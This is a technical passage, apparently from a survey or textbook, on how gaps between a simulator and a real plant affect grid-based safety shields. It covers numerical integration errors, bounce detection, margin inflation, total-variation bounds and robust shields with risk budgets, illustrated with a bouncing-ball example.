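In response to the worry about wrong models, Brorholt and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that, besides the argument from first principles, their formalism can express uncertainty through probabilities. In the oil pump example, nobody knows the exact consumption, so the model adds a random disturbance to the regular pattern.

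Using a range of parameter values works better for shields than one might expect. The safety game counts even improbable successors, so a wider range gives the adversary more moves. If a designer assumes only that each bounce returns between 0.80 and 0.97 times the speed, the adversary can choose 0.80 every time, and the exact game has no safe cells. This result is disappointing but correct, and the designer learns it before anyone builds the machine. The range also covers a floor that changes over time, since the adversary can choose a new value for each bounce.

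The sampled game gains less because Coshy draws values at random and can miss the worst ones. When it draws nine values from a range of 0.80 to 0.97, there is about a one in five chance that none falls below 0.828. Simulating the worst value every time solves this, as long as the designer knows which value is worst.

A designer can only widen the range of a parameter that is already in the model. According to *Booster Gym*, the humanoid robot's developers measured a delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds and trained its controller with delays from 0 to 20 milliseconds. They could do this because they knew about the delay. Widening the range of bounce factors would not make up for a missing delay or for missing drag. It changes what happens at the floor, but between bounces the simulated ball still reaches the same cells, while drag carries the real ball elsewhere. Adding a margin around every predicted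 successor is a more general remedy, but the designer has to find out how large the margin must be.

*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between wrong parameters and missing physics on real hardware. The team built a robot to play Klask, a table game in which each player moves a piece on the board with a magnet underneath. They first trained controllers in a simulator with idealised motors and randomly varied physical parameters, but these failed immediately on the real robot. They then recorded about 12 minutes of the real motors' movements and trained a neural network to predict the next velocity from the previous ten steps (a fifth of a second). Controllers trained with this motor model worked on the robot without any random variation of the parameters.

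Ramachandran and colleagues tried giving the network one, five and ten steps of history. Ten gave the smallest prediction error, which suggests that the motor's next movement depends on more than the latest velocity and command. The magnetic coupling also adds a lag of about 0.4 centimetres when the piece changes direction. These controllers had no shield, but a shield computed from the first simulator would have relied on the same idealised motors.

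Other robots show similar gaps. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) identifies motor dynamics as the main weakness for a small vessel that collects floating waste. When training left out a limit on how fast motor commands may change, the vessel's heading swung widely and it succeeded less often.

*Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) reports large errors in the predicted joint forces even with measured friction and delay in the simulator. It attributes these errors partly to play in the gears and to hysteresis, where the response depends on earlier movements. Both are hidden states for any shield that receives only the current positions and speeds.

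### Errors that only add caution

Some model errors leave the shield safe but make it stricter than necessary. This happens when the simulator's successors include everything the plant can do, along with things it never does, because the induction behind Theorem 1 then holds for the plant as well. For example, if the real floor never returns less than 0.90 times the speed, a player with good timing can save any ball that crosses 4 metres faster than 0.34 m/s. A shield built for 0.85 classifies balls slower than 2.44 m/s at that height as unsavable. If the model is pessimistic enough, the shield may not allow the machine to start at all.

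Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately used such errors when they tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator whose dynamics are too detailed for a safety game. Their simplified model overestimated acceleration and underestimated the brakes, and the shields prevented every collision in the scenarios they tried. In the scenario with pedestrians, though, the car sometimes reached states in which the shield permitted no action, although no safety violation followed. They attribute this to the coarse division into discrete states. If the game had covered every successor state, no permitted action could have led to such a state. Underestimating the brakes therefore did not account for all the differences between the model and CARLA.

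Designers need to take care in deciding which direction of parameter error is cautious. The 2023 shield for the ball simulates only the weakest bounce, so its game omits some real successors. This is still reasonable, because a ball with more energy at one crossing also has more at the next. But if leaving the grid counts as unsafe, a bouncier floor can be more dangerous. The oil tank has no single cautious value for consumption, because it has both an upper and a lower limit. Overestimating consumption protects the tank from running low but makes an overflow look less likely than it is, so the designer has to simulate both ends of the range.

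## What do numerical errors in the simulator do to a shield?

Simulating both ends of a parameter range helps only if the simulator solves its equations correctly at each end. This is easy for the ball in free flight, because an exact formula gives its position at any time. Most plants have no such formula, so their simulators have to approximate.

A differential equation gives the rate at which the state is changing. The simplest way to use it is the explicit Euler method, which takes the rate at the current state, assumes that it stays constant for a short time $h$, moves the state accordingly, and repeats. For the ball, one step is

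$$p_{k+1} = p_k + h\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - g\,h.$$

The computed velocity is exact because gravity is constant. The computed height is wrong because the ball loses speed during the step and the method doesn't account for this until the next step. The Euler step therefore omits the term $-gh^2/2$ from the exact height. This is the local error, the error that a single step adds when it starts from the correct state. With $h = 0.01$ seconds, it is about half a millimetre.

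The global error is the total that has built up by the end of the simulation. One control period $P$ takes $P/h$ steps, and for the ball their local errors simply add up:

$$\frac{P}{h}\cdot\frac{g h^2}{2} = \frac{gPh}{2}.$$

With $P = 0.1$ and $h = 0.01$, the error is 0.0049 metres, about a quarter of the 0.02-metre cell width. This is why the Euler simulator missed the exact height by 5 millimetres in the earlier example. Halving the step would halve the error and double the computation.

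### The direction of the error

The error is only a quarter of a cell, but it has the same sign in every period. The simulated ball is always too high, so it gains energy that the real ball does not, equivalent to 4.9 centimetres of height for each second in the air. Overestimating the energy is dangerous for a shield that has to keep the ball bouncing, because the real ball may stop when the simulated one would not.

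In the earlier calculation, with a bounce factor of 0.85 and weak hits on time, the minimum speed at 4 metres was 2.44 m/s. If the simulator replaces the exact flight with Euler steps of 0.01 seconds but still times hits and bounces perfectly, the minimum drops to about 2.13 m/s. The 5 per cent error in gravity had the same effect.

Semi-implicit Euler, which is common in physics engines, updates the velocity first and then moves the ball at the new velocity. This order reverses the sign of the error. The midpoint method uses the velocity halfway through the step, which is exactly right when the acceleration is constant.

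| Method, steps of 0.01 s | Height error after one period | Minimum speed at 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 4.9 mm too high | 2.13 m/s |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 4.9 mm too low | 2.75 m/s |
| Midpoint | none | 2.44 m/s |

Whether a numerical error makes a shield more cautious depends on the safety property, as it does with wrong parameters. The error from semi-implicit Euler makes a shield more cautious when it has to keep the ball alive, but a shield that had to keep the ball below a ceiling would need the opposite error.

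The grid partly offsets this error, because the adversary's excess freedom lets it remove up to 2 centimetres of height per period, while explicit Euler adds only half a centimetre. A shield built with these steps may therefore be safe in practice, but the shift can still remove a true successor from the lower edge of the recorded set, and then the induction behind Theorem 1 no longer applies. A finer grid makes the problem worse unless the steps shrink too, because on cells of width 0.01 the same error is half a cell and the adversary has less freedom to offset it.

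### What Uppaal does

The effect of numerical errors on a shield depends on the version of the simulator. David, Larsen and colleagues developed the part of Uppaal that runs statistical tests. Their *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2012) describes the integrator as explicit Euler with a fixed step that the user chooses. Their *Uppaal SMC Tutorial* (2015) warns that results may be sensitive to the step size and that Euler's method is unstable for stiff systems, in which some quantities change much faster than others.

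Newer versions of UPPAAL use a Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the rate at several points within each step and combines the results. The version history for Stratego dates the change to February 2019, in release 4.1.20-5. UPPAAL's description of the options menu lists fixed-step Euler for versions 4.1.3 to 4.1.26, except 4.1.20, and adaptive Runge-Kutta for 4.1.20, Stratego and 5.0.0. The 2025 Coshy prototype runs on a beta version of UPPAAL 5.1, so it very probably uses Runge-Kutta too, although the menu description does not name that version.

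Any standard Runge-Kutta method of at least second order solves the ball's free fall exactly, apart from rounding, so the 4.9 millimetres should not appear in Coshy's shield. They could appear if someone rebuilt the example with one of the Euler methods. The ball shield in the 2023 paper by Brorholt and colleagues came from separate code in Julia. The paper gives exact formulas for the flight and for the time until the next bounce, and a program that uses them has no integration error.

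An adaptive method also estimates its local error, usually by comparing two formulas of different accuracy, and shortens the step when the estimate is too large. Uppaal lets the user set one bound on the local error and another on the error that accumulates per unit of model time. Both bounds apply to estimated errors, so the true errors can exceed them. The step also has a minimum length. If the requested accuracy needs a shorter step, Uppaal presumably has to accept a larger error.

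UPPAAL's online documentation gives no default value for this step and refers users of the command-line program to the built-in help text. By contrast, 20-sim's *Euler*, a help page for a commercial simulation program, gives a default step of 0.01, the value used in the calculations above. Anyone who publishes a shield could remove this uncertainty by reporting the software version, the method, the step and the error bounds along with the grid.

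### Bounces between two steps

Integration error shrinks smoothly as the steps get shorter, but jumps such as bounces can cause large errors even when the steps are short. Suppose a simulator checks whether the ball has reached the floor only at the end of each 0.01-second step. A ball falling at 10 m/s travels 0.1 metres in that time, so it can be 0.1 metres, or five cells, below the floor when the simulator detects the bounce.

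The rebound speed then depends on how the program handles a ball that has passed below the floor, which few users would think to look up. At a bounce factor of 0.85, the ball should leave the floor at 8.50 m/s. If the program only reverses the velocity, the ball comes back up through the floor at about 8.47 m/s. If the program also lifts the ball back to the floor, the ball leaves at 8.58 m/s, because it keeps the extra speed it gained while falling below the floor. The first version is slightly pessimistic, and the second is optimistic by about 1 per cent, which is more than a third of the distance between 0.85 and the limit of 0.828.

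The error can be worse if the program's only condition for a bounce is a height below zero. After one step upwards, the ball is still about 1.5 centimetres below the floor, so the program reverses the velocity again and sends the ball down. The ball model by David and colleagues avoids this by also requiring a downward velocity for a bounce.

The usual remedy is event location. When the ball's height changes sign during a step, the simulator goes back and searches for the time of the crossing, for example by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten halvings of a 0.01-second step locate the crossing to within a hundredth of a millisecond, or a tenth of a millimetre at 10 m/s. The simulator then applies the bounce and continues from there. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues give the need for such detection as one reason the ball is hard to analyse.

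David and colleagues describe another solution. In their tool, the integrator is one of several components that each propose a time for the next event, and the tool uses the earliest. If the ball will hit the floor before the Euler step is over, the integrator cuts the step short and recalculates all the rates. Because the velocity is constant within an Euler step, the time to the floor is the height divided by the speed. The tool therefore places the bounce correctly on the simulated path, although that path is slightly too high.

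Event location can fail when a condition becomes true and then false again between two checks. A ball that moves 10 centimetres per step can be in front of a 5-centimetre wall at one check and behind it at the next. A shield built from such runs would contain a transition through the wall without recording a collision. More sample points might reveal the problem, since steps from some of them would probably end inside the wall, but a shorter step is a better fix.

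Even with perfect event location, small errors become large close to a jump. Suppose a ball ends a control period 1 millimetre above the floor, falling at 10 m/s. If the simulator places it a few millimetres lower, the simulated ball has already bounced and is rising at 8.5 m/s. The two velocities differ by 18.5 m/s, or 925 cells. So a designer adding a numerical error bound to a safety margin can't use the height error alone. Near the floor, the margin must also cover the case where only one of the two trajectories includes the bounce.

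### Infinitely many bounces

A bouncing ball can also defeat event location altogether. If it leaves the floor at 1 m/s, it is back after 0.20 seconds. With a factor of 0.85, each flight lasts 0.85 times as long as the one before, and the durations add up to

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1}{9.81\,(1-0.85)} \approx 1.36 \text{ seconds}.$$

In the equations, the ball bounces infinitely many times in the first 1.36 seconds. Systems that do this are called Zeno systems, after Zeno's paradoxes of motion. A simulator that locates every bounce never gets past 1.36 seconds. A simulator that limits the number of bounces per step does get past it, but the last part of the bouncing it computes no longer follows the equations.

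David and colleagues built in a heuristic to detect and abort such runs. But the tool can't detect in general whether time keeps advancing, so their tutorial leaves it to the modeller to make sure that it does.

The ball model avoids the problem because a slow ball on the floor counts as dead and needs no further simulation. The 2023 paper assumes at most one bounce per control period, which is also reasonable for a live ball. If it hits the floor at more than 1 m/s, it leaves at more than 0.85 m/s and stays in the air for at least 0.17 seconds, longer than the control period of 0.1 seconds. The modeller could not avoid the problem this way for a plant whose safe operation includes chattering contacts, such as a valve that rattles in its seat.

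Tools can also change their rules for events from one version to the next. In a post to Uppaal's discussion group, Baugh (2023) reported that Uppaal 5.0.0 rejected a simple bouncing-ball model that an older Stratego version ran without an error. A year later, Baugh got the same message from the ball example that comes with Uppaal. The message was about a bounce that the model did not mark as urgent, where "urgent" means that an event must happen as soon as its condition holds. Getting an error message is much better than getting a simulation in which the ball falls past the floor without warning.

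### Contact as a stiff spring

The ball model treats a bounce as instantaneous. Physics engines, the general-purpose simulators in which many robots learn to walk and grasp, often spread a contact over several steps. In MuJoCo, a widely used engine, a contact behaves roughly like a damped spring. The bodies sink into each other a little, and a solver computes forces that push them apart. The bounce factor then results from the stiffness, damping and step size together.

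The step size can strongly affect the result. Suppose a ball hits a floor that acts as a damped spring, with gravity ignored during the short contact. In the exact solution, the ball leaves at 0.85 times its arrival speed. Explicit Euler gives 0.854 times if the contact lasts 1,000 steps, 0.89 with 100 steps, and 1.09 with 20 steps, so in the last case the ball leaves faster than it arrived. David and colleagues warn about this kind of instability in stiff systems. Semi-implicit Euler gives 0.85 with the same 20 steps.

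Tadrist and Darbois Texier measured an average factor of 0.82 for a volleyball. At 100 steps per contact, explicit Euler would also raise a true factor of 0.82 to about 0.86. No player can be sure of saving a ball with a factor of 0.82, but in the simulator a player would appear able to do so with a comfortable margin.

Numerical error and model error are hard to separate in a contact solver. An engineer who adjusts the stiffness and damping until the simulated ball matches a filmed one has tuned them for one step size. If a colleague later doubles the step to save time, the bounce changes even though every physical parameter is the same. A shield built after that change would be based on a simulator that no longer matches the film, and comparing the two parameter files would not show why.

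### Sets that contain the exact solution

Validated integration computes a set that is guaranteed to contain the exact state, rather than a single approximate state. For each step, it first finds a region that the state can't leave during the step. It then bounds the rate of change over that region and uses the bounds to enclose the next state.

For example, suppose a basketball is falling through air at 10 m/s, and the method has bounded its acceleration between −7.6 and −7.4 m/s² for the next 0.01 seconds. Its velocity must then change by between −0.076 and −0.074 m/s over that time, however the acceleration varies within those bounds. A strict implementation also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can't push the true value out of the set.

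The method can also start from a set, such as a whole cell. The result then contains the successors of every state in that cell, including those between sample points. This removes sampling error and numerical error in one operation.

The computed sets grow because a computer can store only simple shapes. The method has to enclose each result in a new shape, and every enclosure adds states that the system can't reach. If a method rotates a box through a full turn in many small steps and draws a new upright box around it after each one, the final box is about 535 times as wide as the first. Better shapes reduce this growth but take longer to compute. Schupp and Ábrahám, in *Efficient dynamic error reduction for hybrid systems reachability analysis*, explain that faster computations are less precise and produce more false alarms. With the tools they discuss, the only way to remove a false alarm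 is to restart the whole search with different settings.

The Aalborg group's comparison of JuliaReach with sampling shows the drawbacks of this for the ball. For JuliaReach, the team replaced the random bounce factor with the full range of possible values. All three runs below used 3.6 million cells of width 0.01.

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 19 min | Shield with no unsafe run in the test |
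| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state counts as unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Shield safe by construction |

JuliaReach took about 130 times as long as sampling. Each query took only about 20 milliseconds, but with two actions per cell, the shield required more than seven million queries. The ball is an easy case because its motion between bounces is linear, and Brorholt and colleagues expect nonlinear plants to be harder.

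The run with a step of 0.002 took more than a day and produced no usable shield. Its sets contained so many extra successors that the elimination removed the cell where the ball starts. This is probably because such tools often enclose all the motion during a time step, and in 0.002 seconds a ball at 10 m/s travels 2 centimetres, the width of two cells. On the coarser grid, with cells of width 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists, although sampling had produced a shield there that passed the test.

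These failures are on the safe side, because a step that is too long in a validated method makes the shield refuse too much, which the user notices at once. In an ordinary simulator, the same mistake can make the shield permit a fatal action without any warning in the output. Where both methods produced a shield, the two shields largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly stricter. This agreement suggests that sampling did not miss many important successors, since that would probably have caused larger differences.

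The agreement between the two methods is not evidence about the effect of air resistance, because both used equations without it. If its equations included drag, a validated method would cover every drag coefficient in a given range, whereas Coshy would draw only a few at random. JuliaReach's set provably contains the solution of the free-fall equations, which have no drag term, but after one control period at 10 m/s a real basketball is more than twenty cells away from that solution.

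## When can a shield absorb the difference between simulator and plant?

If a predicted successor set misses the real basketball's next state by twenty cells, the designer can correct the set by enlarging it by twenty cells. Enlarging every predicted successor set in this way is called inflation. Inflation gives a shield that is provably safe for the plant if the designer knows how far the plant can deviate from the simulator in one control period.

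### The inflated game

Let $f(s,a)$ be the simulator's next state from state $s$ under action $a$, and $F(s,a)$ the plant's. The distance between them is the one-step gap. Suppose that for every state and action, the two differ by at most $e$ in each state variable. In the inflated game, a cell $C'$ counts as a successor of $C$ under $a$ if it contains any point within $e$ of a state that the simulator can reach from $C$:

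$$C \xrightarrow{a}_e C' \iff \exists s \in C,\ \exists x \in C' :\ \|x - f(s,a)\| \le e,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest difference in any one variable. The elimination algorithm runs as before, but on this larger relation, and returns a set of safe cells $\mathcal{S}_e$ and a shield $\nu_e$.

If the plant starts in a cell of $\mathcal{S}_e$ and the controller takes only actions that $\nu_e$ permits, the plant is in a safe state at every decision. As with Theorem 1, it is enough to show that a permitted action in a safe cell always takes the plant to a safe cell:

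1. Suppose the plant is in state $s$, in a cell $C$ of $\mathcal{S}_e$, and the controller takes a permitted action $a$. The plant moves to $F(s,a)$. This state is within $e$ of $f(s,a)$, so its cell is a successor of $C$ in the inflated game.
2. Because $a$ is permitted, all successors of $C$ under $a$ in the inflated game belong to $\mathcal{S}_e$. The plant's new cell is one of them, and the argument repeats.

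The proof needs only the bound $e$, not the plant's equations. If the simulator or the plant is random, the proof still holds as long as every possible next state of the plant lies within $e$ of some possible next state of the simulator.

Control theorists have a general form of this argument. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) introduced a relation between a complex system and a simpler model. If this relation holds, a controller built for the model also works on the system. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) defines the relation by two conditions. Every action the model offers must be available in the system, and every transition the system can make under that action must have a matching transition in the model. Inflation is one way to meet the second condition. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud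 (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, prove the result for grids and let the margin vary by state and action.

### Why one period is enough

A bound for 0.1 seconds protects a ball for an unlimited time, even though small errors in a forecast usually grow. With a bounce factor of 0.85 and hits that are weak but on time, a ball needs to rise through 4 metres at 2.44 m/s to stay in play. By the earlier formula, a ball that starts 0.01 m/s above this minimum crosses that height at 3.43 m/s after ten rounds, while one that starts 0.01 m/s below it fails to reach the hammer in the tenth round. An error of 0.02 m/s in the starting speed could therefore lead a program forecasting ten rounds ahead to predict that a ball will stay in play when it won't.

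In general, suppose that one step of the model multiplies an existing error by up to $L$ and that the one-step gap adds up to $e$. After $k$ steps without a new measurement, the error can be as large as

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $L > 1$ this grows exponentially. Near the minimum speed, $L$ is about 1.65 per round for the ball.

The shield measures the real state at the start of every period, so it doesn't need such a forecast. If the ball is slower than the simulator predicted, the shield looks up the slower speed, and the error doesn't carry over into the next prediction.

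The elimination algorithm already accounts for repeated gaps between simulator and plant. In the inflated game, the adversary may use the full margin $e$ in every period, always in the worst direction. The algorithm traces the consequences through as many rounds as necessary and removes every cell from which they could lead to failure. Errors that would build up in a forecast therefore make the inflated shield stricter.

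### The conditions

The shield must know the plant's state. If each measurement can be wrong by up to $m$, the designer can solve the game over measured states. To do this, the designer enlarges each cell by $m$ before computing its successors, then enlarges the successors by $e + m$ and the unsafe region by $m$. For a ball in free fall, a measurement error requires about twice as much margin as a model error of the same size. *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (2017) describes a grid method that accepts separate bounds for measurement errors and for disturbances of the dynamics.

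The next state must depend only on $s$ and $a$. With a hidden delay, it also depends on earlier actions that have not yet taken effect, so $F(s,a)$ is not a single state. The proof still works if $e$ covers every possible response, but this can require a very large margin, because a pending blow can change the ball's velocity by many metres per second.

The bound must also hold wherever the plant can go under the shield, though the proof uses it only for safe cells and permitted actions. A set of test runs cannot establish that the bound holds in all these cases, since the gap may be larger in a state that nobody tried. Estimating $e$ from measurements is a separate problem.

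A shield built from samples needs a further margin for the points between samples. With three sample points per dimension in a cell of width 0.02, every state is within 0.005 of a sample in both height and velocity. Over one period of free fall, this difference grows to at most 0.0055 m in height and stays at 0.005 m/s in velocity. Inflating each sampled result by these amounts covers every successor in free fall without a tool such as JuliaReach.

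Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, add the same kind of margin when they bound the gap itself. They compare two models at a finite set of states and fit a function of state and action that is at least as large as every observed gap. They then add $L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample and $L$ limits how fast the gap and the fitted function can change. In their pendulum example, with $\varepsilon = 0.0056$, the bound on the velocity gap was 0.066, of which about 0.041 was the margin for unsampled states. They say the bound has "100% correctness guarantees", but they also estimated the rates of change from a finite number of samples, and the bound can fail if an estimate is too low.

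Both margins become too large to be useful at jumps. In the earlier example, a ball 1 millimetre above the floor and a ball that had just bounced differed in velocity by 18.5 m/s. A margin based on rates of change would have to allow for 18.5 m/s per millimetre. At 5 millimetres from the nearest sample, that is more than 92 m/s, over three times the grid's velocity range. The one-step gap has the same problem near the floor.

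A designer who used 18.5 m/s as the margin everywhere would get no shield. For each cell where a bounce is possible but not certain, it is better to compute the successors with and without the bounce, inflate each set by a small margin, and include both. But this requires knowing where the jumps are, which a pure black-box simulator does not show.

### What inflation costs

In two dimensions with cells of width 0.02, a point inflated by 0.01 in each direction touches 4 cells. Inflated by 0.1, it touches 11 cells in each dimension, or 121 in total. The shield permits an action only if all of these cells are safe. In four dimensions, a margin of 0.1 would give a single point 14,641 successors.

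The number of cells affects computing time, but the loss of safe states is more serious. The next table shows an approximate calculation for the ball with a bounce factor of 0.85. Every hit is weak and on time, and in every period the adversary lowers the ball by $e$ metres and slows it by $e$ metres per second.

| Margin $e$ | Cells touched by one inflated point | Minimum speed at 4 m |
|---|---|---|
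| 0 | 1 | 2.44 m/s |
| 0.01 | 4 | 3.62 m/s |
| 0.02 | 9 | 5.47 m/s |
| 0.1 | 121 | no safe speed |

The safe set disappears when $e$ reaches about 0.022, just over the width of one cell. In practice it disappears sooner, because the player's hits can be late and the grid gives the adversary some freedom even before any inflation. Air resistance alone changes the velocity of a basketball at 10 m/s by about 0.23 m/s per period, ten times what the ball's shield can tolerate.

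A finer grid can help. In the 2023 experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, the method found no safe start for a car following another car when the cells had width 1, but it did with width 0.5, which required eight times as many cells. However, a finer grid reduces only the freedom that comes from the grid, not $e$, so if a margin of 0.1 leaves the player without any safe strategy, no grid can restore one.

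Letting the margin depend on the state is more promising. Drag grows with the square of the speed, so at 2 m/s it changes the basketball's velocity by only about 0.009 m/s per period. Using a margin of 0.23 m/s for every state makes the shield far too strict for slow balls. Even the best margin would not help with the basketball, because a player can't be sure of saving the ball on this floor. For a plant with more reserve, a state-dependent margin could determine whether the machine is allowed to start.

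Sangeerth and colleagues used a state-dependent margin to keep a pendulum's angle between 0 and 0.2 radians. They designed one controller from simple equations and another from the same equations with the margin, then ran both in the physics engine PyBullet. The first let the pendulum leave the permitted range, while the second kept it inside but accepted fewer starting states. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs began in different states, and the researchers note that both controllers would have kept the pendulum in range from a starting state that both accept. PyBullet also stood in for the real pendulum, so the experiment shows that a margin can absorb the difference between two models.

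### The slack in the grid

A shield built without a deliberate margin may still tolerate small errors because the adversary has excess freedom. Brorholt and colleagues write that the transition relation of a grid is "often robust against small approximation errors". They mean sampling errors, but the same reasoning could apply to a plant that differs slightly from its simulator.

The argument is sound but limited. A cell counts as a successor even if the simulator reaches only one corner of it, so the rest of the cell leaves room for errors. The amount of room depends on where the simulator's successor states land.

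For the cell with heights from 6.00 to 6.02 and velocities from 2.08 to 2.10, the velocities after one period without a hit lie between 1.099 and 1.119. The successor cells cover the range from 1.08 to 1.12, so the plant's velocity can be 0.019 m/s lower than predicted without leaving them, but only 0.001 m/s higher. Gravity changes the velocity by 0.981 m/s in each period, which is 49.05 cell widths, so every cell in free fall has the same slack.

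Drag slows a falling ball, which makes its velocity higher (less negative), and there is almost no slack in that direction. For a basketball, drag exceeds the 0.001 m/s of slack once the ball is falling at only about 0.7 m/s. With a different cell width or control period, the slack might have been large in this direction and tiny in the other. It can be anything from zero to one cell width, and it gets smaller as the grid gets finer, so a designer who wants to rely on it has to calculate it.

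Reaching an unpredicted cell does no harm if that cell is safe, so what matters is how far the predicted successors are from the edge of the safe set. For each cell and permitted action, Ait Si and colleagues compute the largest margin by which the set of predicted successors can grow and still stay inside the safe set. If the real one-step gap between simulator and plant is smaller than this margin for every cell and action, the existing shield is safe for the plant, and there is no need to solve the game again.

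This replaces "often robust" with a number for each cell. The number can be very small, because a most permissive shield allows actions up to the edge of the safe set. In one example, a simulated robot had to keep returning to a region while avoiding obstacles. The tolerated error ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, with a mean of 0.0794. The robot completed the task in a 100-step run with disturbances at the computed limit, but drove into an obstacle in another run with larger disturbances.

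Ait Si and colleagues take the second run as evidence that their limit is tight, but they prove only that above the limit, the inflated game's result differs from the original game's at some stage of the computation. This removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a failure.

### When the gap is a probability

The inflation result concerns whether the plant's next state can fall outside a set. For a plant with random behaviour, any bound on the distance may be too large to be useful, and the designer may only know that large deviations are rare. A common measure for this case is the total-variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when they have no outcome in common.

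Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's distribution over next states is within total-variation distance $d$ of the plant's. Imagine running the two side by side, from the same start and with the same shielded agent. One can draw the two next states jointly so that they are equal with probability at least $1-d$, while each still has its correct distribution. As long as the runs agree, the agent faces the same choice in both. The probability that they differ for the first time at any given step is at most $d$, so the probability that they differ at all within $H$ steps is at most $Hd$. If they never differ, either both fail or neither does. Therefore

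$$\left|\,P_{\text{plant}}(\text{failure within } H) - P_{\text{simulator}}(\text{failure within } H)\,\right| \le Hd.$$

If $d$ is 0.0001, the failure probabilities in the simulator and the plant can differ by up to 0.12 over the 1,200 steps of a two-minute run. The 2025 test limited the failure probability in the simulator to 0.00053, but the limit for a plant with this $d$ would be about 0.12, more than two hundred times as high. After 10,000 steps, or less than 17 minutes, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the plant's failure probability.

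*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a slightly better bound. At least a fraction $1-d$ of the probability that the two distributions share survives each step, so after $H$ steps they differ by at most $1-(1-d)^H$. For the ball this gives 0.113 instead of 0.12. Lobel and Parr also show that their bound on the resulting error in expected reward is the best possible. Their example has a state that the system never leaves in one model but leaves with a small probability $d$ at each step in the other. If leaving means failure, the failure probabilities after $H$ steps differ by exactly $1-(1-d)^H$.

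*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training better simulators, not from a tighter analysis of the gap.

Errors accumulate in this bound, unlike in the inflation result. An inflated set contains every next state of the plant, so no step can take the plant outside the safe set. With a total-variation gap of $d$, there is a chance of up to $d$ at each step that the plant does something the shield did not account for, and measuring the state again in the next period may be too late.

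Total variation is also a poor measure for small shifts in a predictable system. If a simulator always places the ball 5 millimetres too high, the simulated and real next states never coincide, so $d$ is 1. Inflation handles this error with a margin of 0.005. The bound is weak even for the random bounce. If the real bounce factor is uniform between 0.84 and 0.97 instead of 0.85 and 0.97, it falls below the simulator's range one time in thirteen. This makes $d$ about 0.077 for a period with a bounce, and $Hd$ reaches 1 after thirteen bounces.

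### Robust shields

A designer can also build uncertainty about probabilities into the shield from the start. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robust Markov decision process, which has a set of probability distributions over next states for each state and action instead of a single distribution. An adversary picks from this set at every step. The robust process plays a similar role to the inflated game, with sets of distributions in place of sets of successor cells.

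The sets come from samples. For each state and action, the method draws many next states, counts how often each one occurs, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for its probability, as Uppaal does for the failure probability of a shield. The designer can make the intervals wide enough that all of them are correct at once with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent.

Counting samples can't prove that a transition is impossible. If a next state never occurs in 20,000 samples, its probability may still be as high as about 0.0003 at the confidence level of the earlier tests. The method therefore requires advance knowledge of which transitions exist, or at least a lower bound on the probability of any existing transition.

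The next step is to calculate the risk in each state. Let $\beta(s)$ be an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$ if the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary as harmfully as possible. It is 1 in bad states. In all other states, the worst-case Bellman operator computes

$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

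where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions for $s$ and $a$. In words, the agent picks the action with the lowest risk after the adversary has picked the worst distribution. Any $\beta$ that this operator does not increase in any state is a valid upper bound.

Bounding the risk in each state is not enough, because a policy can take many acceptable risks whose total is unacceptable. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a common type of probabilistic shield has this flaw. It blocks any action that is too much riskier than the safest one available, but it keeps no record of risks already taken, so it doesn't guarantee any overall level of safety.

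Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this with a violation budget. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted failure probability, say 0.05. With each action, it assigns every possible next state a budget of at least that state's $\beta$. The expected budget after the step must not exceed the current one, even under the worst distribution.

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 0.05, and an action leads either to state A, with $\beta = 0.01$, or to state B, with $\beta = 0.2$. If B occurred in 15 per cent of the samples, the estimated risk is $0.85 \times 0.01 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.0385$, which is within the budget. But if the interval for B's probability runs from 0.05 to 0.25, the worst-case risk is 0.0575, and the shield blocks the action. More samples might narrow the interval to between 0.10 and 0.20. The worst-case risk is then 0.048, so the shield allows the action and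 leaves 0.002 of the budget unused. The agent could add this to its budget in the next state, giving it 0.012 in A or 0.202 in B.

A bad state needs a budget of 1. Since the expected budget never rises above 0.05, the probability of reaching a bad state can't exceed 0.05.

Dividing the budget also avoids an impossibility result. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee probabilistic safety and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a door that leads to certain failure, and the permitted failure probability is 0.5. A policy that uses the fatal door in only one room is safe, but a policy that uses it in both is not. A shield that observes only the current room can't distinguish these policies. With a budget, the agent must commit before the toss, for example by assigning a budget of 1 to the first room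 and 0 to the second. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove that, under certain conditions, their shield admits every safe policy of the robust model, or comes close to doing so.

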